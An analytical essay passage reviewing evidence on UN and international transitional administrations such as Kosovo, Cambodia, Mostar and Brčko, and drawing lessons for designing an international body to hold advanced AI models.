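The ranking of these missions depends on how researchers define success. The most modest test is whether war returned. Other tests are whether the mission completed its mandate, whether the institutions it left behind worked, and whether the inhabitants came to govern themselves.

The UN mission in West New Guinea did well on its mandate, since it handed the territory to the agreed successor after seven months, but very badly on self-government. Kosovo had nearly the opposite result, since the UN mission there is still open after 27 years but most people live under a government they elect. In Cambodia, the UN held the election it had promised, but the losing party kept control of most of the police. Eastern Slavonia stayed at peace and returned to Croatia on time, though tens of thousands of Serbs left.

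Whether a mission counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. RAND, an American research organisation, rated the East Timor mission a success in 2005, but a year later the country's soldiers and police were shooting at each other.

Some studies combine the tests. *Keeping or Building Peace* measures "inclusive peace", which requires both less violence and wider political participation. A mission that leaves behind a quiet dictatorship therefore doesn't count as a success, but a single score can make it unclear whether violence or participation improved. Differences in measurement like these help explain why studies disagree. Fortna (2004) found that the few studies of whether peacekeeping makes peace last had contradicted one another because they used different cases and measures.

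### Evidence from civil wars

The largest studies cover civil wars, because there are far more of them than territorial administrations. Doyle and Sambanis's *International Peacebuilding* (2000) analysed 124 civil wars since the Second World War. It used logistic regression, which estimates how one factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding other recorded factors constant. A large UN mission with civilian tasks, such as overseeing elections and reforming institutions, multiplied the odds of success by 23. A country with a 20 per cent chance of success without such a mission would have about an 85 per cent chance with one.

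They later extended the work to 129 wars and added case studies. Doyle (2007), in *The John W. Holmes Lecture*, summarises the result as a triangle whose area represents the prospects of peace. One side is hostility, which grows with the number of factions, deaths and refugees. The second is local capacity, which is lower in a poor or badly damaged country. The third is international capacity, meaning the mission's authority, troops and money. A mission therefore needs more authority and troops where the war was worse or the local state is weaker. The model accounts for about 75 per cent of successes and failures, and Doyle attributes the rest to leadership and tactics.

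In Doyle's simpler comparisons, the apparent effect of a UN operation depends on the measure. Among treaties in which former enemies shared power, more than 78 per cent lasted with an operation and fewer than 68 per cent without one. Among peace treaties overall, 85 per cent lasted with an operation and 88 per cent without, which shows no apparent benefit. According to *Evaluating Multilateral Interventions*, *International Peacebuilding* and its sequel also found that missions with the parties' consent made a larger difference than those without it.

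The figure of 23 is much less reliable than it looks. The data contained only seven of these large missions, and all seven followed a signed treaty, whereas only about a fifth of the other wars had one. The estimate therefore depends on extrapolating to wars unlike any that such a mission had entered. Adding a single term that lets a mission's effect vary with the length of the war barely changes how well the model fits the past data. But it reverses some of the advice, because missions help most after short wars in the original model and do almost nothing there in the altered one.

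Sambanis and Doyle (2007) defended their estimates in *No Easy Choices*. Their critics replied in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* that for some questions the historical record contains too little information to be a guide. They showed, without showing that the missions failed, that one cannot infer from seven missions in unusually favourable conditions what would have happened elsewhere. The same problem is the main difficulty in applying the record of territories to AI.

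### What set the better missions apart

RAND studied fewer cases more closely, comparing eight missions led by the UN with eight led by the United States, including the occupations of Germany and Japan. In 2004, seven of the UN's eight countries were at peace and six were democratic. For the American missions, both figures were four. RAND offers three possible explanations: a different choice of cases might have given a different result, the Americans had harder cases, or the UN had learned more from its mistakes. UN officials often moved from one mission to the next, while the United States tended to staff each operation as if it were the first.

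Troop numbers explain some of the differences within the sample. At its peak, the force in Eastern Slavonia had 34 soldiers per thousand inhabitants, compared with 20 in Kosovo, 10 in East Timor and 2 in Cambodia. RAND rated Eastern Slavonia and East Timor successful, Kosovo mostly successful and Cambodia partially successful. But a large force seems to matter most when someone is likely to challenge it. RAND also rated El Salvador a success, though the UN had fewer than 0.1 soldiers per thousand inhabitants there. Both sides had fought to a stalemate and lost their foreign backers, so they had their own reasons to stop fighting.

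Lise Howard, a political scientist at Georgetown University, examined ten completed UN missions in *UN Peacekeeping in Civil Wars* (2008). She judged each mission by whether it carried out its mandate and whether the institutions it had worked on functioned after it left. She found that successful missions had the consent of the warring parties and a Security Council that agreed on the aim but did not care too intensely about it. Great powers with strong interests tend to pull a mission in their own direction. Successful missions also learned in the field, by gathering information locally and changing course when their first plan failed.

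Learning is an appealing explanation for success because a mission can influence how well it learns. But it is hard to measure fairly, because a researcher who knows that a mission succeeded may be more inclined to describe its changes of plan as learning. East Timor's administrator brought local leaders into his cabinet after nine months of complaints. On Howard's account this would count in his favour, but by then he also risked little by doing it.

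The best recent statistical work is about democracy. Blair, Di Salvatore and Smidt (2023), in *UN Peacekeeping and Democratization in Conflict-Affected Countries*, studied UN missions in Africa between 1991 and 2016. They mostly compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything about the country that doesn't change, such as its colonial history. On a scale from 0 to 1, their model predicts a democracy score of 0.459 for a country where the UN has a mandate to promote democracy and 0.338 for a country where it doesn't.

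The Security Council may give such mandates to countries that were about to become more democratic anyway. Blair and colleagues address this by using the Council's habit of copying text from one mandate into the next. When such clauses are common in mandates, a mission is more likely to get one regardless of conditions in its country, so any improvement that tracks how common the clauses are is probably due to the mission. The method fails if the same trend also led other donors to promote democracy there.

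An extra thousand civilian staff went with a gain of 0.035 points, compared with 0.008 for an extra thousand uniformed staff. Missions also did better when they worked through the host government rather than bypassing it, but only once a peace process had begun. Blair's *UN Peacekeeping and the Rule of Law* found a similar pattern for courts and policing, where the relationship was weak while fighting continued.

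In *Computational and Robustness Reproducibility of UN Peacekeeping and Democratization in Conflict-Affected Countries*, Oswald and Walterskirchen (2024) reran the democracy analysis with other statistical methods and got the same findings, which makes those findings more reliable than most in this field. But the UN did not govern any of these African countries, and most of the data come from years when its missions were still there.

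### The case for trusteeship

The best-known argument for outsiders governing more boldly is James Fearon and David Laitin's *Neotrusteeship and the Problem of Weak States* (2004). They thought most civil wars since 1945 had grown out of weak states that could not police their own countryside. A ceasefire and an election do not cure that weakness, so peacekeepers who leave after the vote may soon have to return. Fearon and Laitin wanted a single state with its own interests in the country to lead each mission under UN oversight, because they expected it to stay longer and coordinate better than a loose coalition. The mission would also build up local tax collection until the country could pay for its own security.

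In *Why International Trusteeship Fails* (2014), David Lake and Christopher Fariss tested whether trusteeship leaves countries with more capable governments. They matched states that had been under trusteeship with similar states that had not, and compared the public services each provided. They found no evidence that trusteeship had helped.

Lake and Fariss blame politics, because a trustee and the local politicians it works with each have their own interests. Lake developed the point in *The Statebuilder's Dilemma* (2016), which argues that a state willing to pay for a long mission usually wants something from the country. Such a state therefore backs leaders who will provide what it wants, and those leaders tend to have less support at home. Fearon and Laitin count on a strong interest to keep a trustee committed, but Lake thinks that same interest undermines the trustee's work.

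The evidence does not clearly favour either side. Matching can balance only recorded differences, and trusteeships may have gone to places that were worse in unrecorded ways. There were also so few trusteeships that a real but moderate benefit could go undetected. Two of RAND's cases support having a leading state. Australian troops secured East Timor before the UN took over, and British troops rescued the UN mission in Sierra Leone after rebels had taken many of its soldiers hostage. But in both cases the UN ran the mission and the leading state supplied force for a time, which is a much smaller role than a trustee's.

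Krasner and Risse (2014) argue in *External Actors State Building and Service Provision* that outsiders do better when local people accept them, when they have enough resources and a settled organisation, and when the task is simple. This could reconcile some of these results. Vaccinating children is simpler than building an honest police force, so a trustee could do well at one and fail at the other in the same country.

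### Mostar and Brčko

The Bosnian towns of Mostar and Brčko come closest to a controlled comparison. Both had mixed populations before the war, which left each town divided. According to *Local Institutional Engineering*, nationalist authorities in each town tried to secure their claim by settling as many refugees from their own community as possible. Outsiders then tried to reunite both towns, but had very different powers in each.

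The European Union administered Mostar from July 1994 to July 1996, under an agreement that Croat and Bosniak leaders had signed. Its administrator, Hans Koschnick, had about 144 million ecu (the euro's forerunner) to spend, but fewer than 200 European police and no troops. His staff repaired homes, schools and bridges on both sides of the town. In February 1996 he drew the boundaries of a central district that the two communities were to run together. A Croat crowd attacked his car, and EU governments then accepted a smaller district to satisfy the Croat leaders. Koschnick resigned. The town was still divided when the EU administration left, and it had no single city government until the High Representative imposed one in 2004.

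The Dayton agreement left a tribunal to decide who got Brčko, a town held by Serb forces. In February 1997 the tribunal postponed its decision and provided for a supervisor, the American diplomat Robert Farrand, whose orders overrode local law. As Doyle describes it, Farrand "became law and order" with the help of an American cavalry battalion. The Arbitral Tribunal's *Final Award* of March 1999 found that Republika Srpska, the Serb-run half of Bosnia, had engaged in "systematic non-compliance" with the peace agreement while it held the town. The tribunal made the area a self-governing district under the Bosnian state instead of giving it to either half of the country. It also kept the power to change the award and give the territory to one half if the other seriously obstructed the new district.

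The district merged its police forces and, from 2001, its schools. About three years after the district was formed, the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, reported that many people expelled during the war had returned. In 2012, according to OHR's *Brcko Supervision*, the High Representative judged progress good enough to close the Brčko office and suspend the supervisor's functions.

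Force, and the determination of the governments behind it, explains the early difference better than money does. When a crowd defied Koschnick, the governments backing him gave way. He had plenty of money, while Farrand began with very little. The generous donations that Brčko later received were partly a result of the regime's success, since the Crisis Group credits the American-led supervision with attracting them. The Brčko tribunal also had something to take from a party that obstructed it, because it could award the town itself. In Kosovo, meeting the UN's standards earned only talks about final status.

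The tribunal's method had drawbacks. By 1999 displaced Bosniaks and Croats were beginning to give up hope of going home, and the supervisor had warned the Arbitral Tribunal that it would be almost impossible to persuade donors to contribute before a final decision. Brčko also did worse than Mostar on self-government at first. Mostar held elections in June 1996, while Brčko's supervisor put off district elections until 2004, partly to keep nationalist parties from taking over new institutions. By 2011 the International Crisis Group thought supervision was "no longer helping".

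Mostar and Brčko differed in too many ways for a comparison of the two to show which difference explains their results. The EU arrived in Mostar sixteen months before the Dayton agreement, while the wider war was still going on, and Farrand started in Brčko more than a year after the agreement. The towns also differed in their troops, foreign sponsors and deadlines, and in whether they had a tribunal.

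### Seven features in six missions

The table compares the two towns and four better-known missions on seven features. A question mark means the entry is disputed or depends on a definition. The last two rows are outcomes.

| | Cambodia | Mostar | Eastern Slavonia | Brčko | Kosovo | East Timor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties had settled who would take over | Yes | No? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
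| Those in possession consented | Yes? | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Yes |
| Strong force on arrival | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One head for troops and civilians | Yes | No | Yes | No? | No | Yes |
| Mandate had an end date | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Independent body could overrule the mission | No | No? | No | Yes? | No? | No |
| Mission controlled public revenue | No? | No | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Yes |
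| *Planned successor took over within three years* | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *Planned institutions worked at handover* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? |

Several of the entries with question marks could reasonably be reversed. Mostar's leaders had agreed in principle on a united city but not on its internal boundaries. In Cambodia, the mission had the right to control the finance ministry, but its own staff disagreed about whether it ever did. Croatia paid many of the salaries in Eastern Slavonia. In Brčko, the tribunal could revise the whole settlement, but residents could not challenge the supervisor's orders in court.

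Two features exactly match the first outcome, whether the successor was in charge within three years. The parties had settled who would take over, and one person headed both the soldiers and the civilians. Neither feature matches the second outcome, what the mission left behind, which lines up with a strong force and control of revenue. The lesson to draw from the six missions therefore depends on which outcome the reader cares about.

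Matches between design features and success are weak evidence because there are so few cases. Suppose ten features have nothing to do with success, and a coin toss decides whether each of six missions has each feature. Each feature then has 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns across the missions. Two of these separate the successes from the failures perfectly, one in which all the successes and none of the failures have the feature, and one in which the reverse is true. Each feature therefore has a 1 in 32 chance of a perfect match, and the chance that at least one of the ten matches perfectly is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰, or about 27 per cent.

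With the seven features in the table, the chance that at least one matches a given outcome perfectly by luck is 20 per cent. The chance of two perfect matches would be about 2 per cent if the features were independent, but they probably aren't. Great powers that agree about a territory's future also find it easier to put their troops under somebody else's command, so one underlying agreement may account for both matches. Anyone choosing the features also already knows how the missions ended, which may bias the choice.

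A dozen missions would cut the 27 per cent to about half of 1 per cent, but only if they were independent of one another. Four of the six in the table took place in the former Yugoslavia within a few years and involved many of the same governments.

### Hard cases and missions that never began

Comparisons of success rates can also mislead because governments choose where to send missions. Suppose that without a mission, peace would last after 90 per cent of easy wars and 60 per cent of hard ones, and that a mission raises the rate for hard wars by 15 percentage points. If the UN goes only to the hard wars, peace will last after 75 per cent of them and 90 per cent of the easy ones, so the missions will look harmful even though they helped. Doyle thinks something like this explains why treaties with a UN operation lasted slightly less often than treaties without one.

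Selection can also make missions look better than they are. The Security Council tends to create a territorial administration only when the great powers agree and the parties have at least signed something, so the consent row in the table has no plain "No". However much a feature matters, it cannot explain why some missions did better than others if every mission shares it. The evidence that consent matters comes largely from places where the UN never got to govern, such as Namibia.

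Adding the missions that never began would also change other rows of the table. The treaty for Trieste settled the territory's status in detail, but its governor never arrived. If the table counted Trieste as a failure, a prior settlement would no longer perfectly separate the successes from the failures. The powers must still want the agreement when they have to act on it.

The sample includes only missions that began, so it provides almost no evidence about how to get a mission started. This gap is serious for AI because the owners of frontier models could prevent a custodian from ever starting work.

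### What an AI body's founders could choose

Consent and a strong force have the most evidence behind them, but they are also the features that a body's founders control least. For an international AI body, the closest equivalent to a strong force on arrival would be off-switches that worked before it took on any responsibilities, and Washington and Beijing would have to allow them.

Howard's condition that the great powers not care too intensely would also be hard for an AI body to meet. The United States cared little who governed Eastern Slavonia's villages, so long as the region did not start another war. If American and Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI was close, they would care about it more than almost anything else.

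Founders can partly choose whether to have an agreed successor. They could refuse to start until they had settled who would eventually get the models, though this could mean a long delay. Or they could copy Brčko, leave the question open, and let a tribunal penalise whoever obstructed the arrangement. In a pooled project, for example, each member might have a share of the computing time, and the tribunal could transfer part of an offender's share to the others. This would work against a member whose share ran on chips abroad, but under MacAskill's plan half the chips would be on American soil, where the tribunal would have no troops to enforce a transfer.

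MacAskill's plan also resembles what Fearon and Laitin wanted, because a single state with a large stake, the United States, would lead it. Lake's objection then applies, because that stake would give the United States strong reason both to stay committed and to steer the project towards American ends.

Founders were free to give a mission an end date, a single director, independent review and a secure source of income. Comparing the missions gives little evidence that these features helped. Mostar had an end date and still failed, and almost none of the missions had independent review, so nobody can compare results with and without it. Individual cases, such as the contaminated camps in Kosovo, provide a better argument for review.

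Timing is another design choice. Doyle compares a peace mission to a mining contract, in which the investor loses bargaining power once it has invested its money. The UN is strongest on the day the parties sign, when they need it and it has spent nothing. After it has committed billions and its reputation, the parties can threaten to let the mission fail. An AI project would lose bargaining power in the same way once it had built data centres in a host state, so its founders should get the host to pass the necessary laws on ownership, visas and inspection before construction starts.

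The founders could also plan for deadlock, as they did in the Paris agreements on Cambodia. A council of the four factions decided by consensus. If the factions did not agree, Prince Sihanouk could decide, and if he did not, the head of the UN mission could. No faction could legally block the process, although the Khmer Rouge and Hun Sen's officials still did in practice.

The findings on civilian staff and simple tasks apply less directly to AI. An AI body might benefit more from extra engineers than from extra guards, and might do well to count chips for a few years before trying to decide who can use them. If AI progress were very fast, though, it might not have time to wait.

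Finally, the founders would have to decide how to tell whether the body was working. When a territory returns to war, something has clearly gone wrong. But if an AI custodian held its models for ten years without a disaster, that would not show it had prevented one, because there might have been none to prevent. Before the body opened, the founders could set tests that do not depend on a disaster, such as hiding a small cluster of chips and timing how long the inspectors take to find it.
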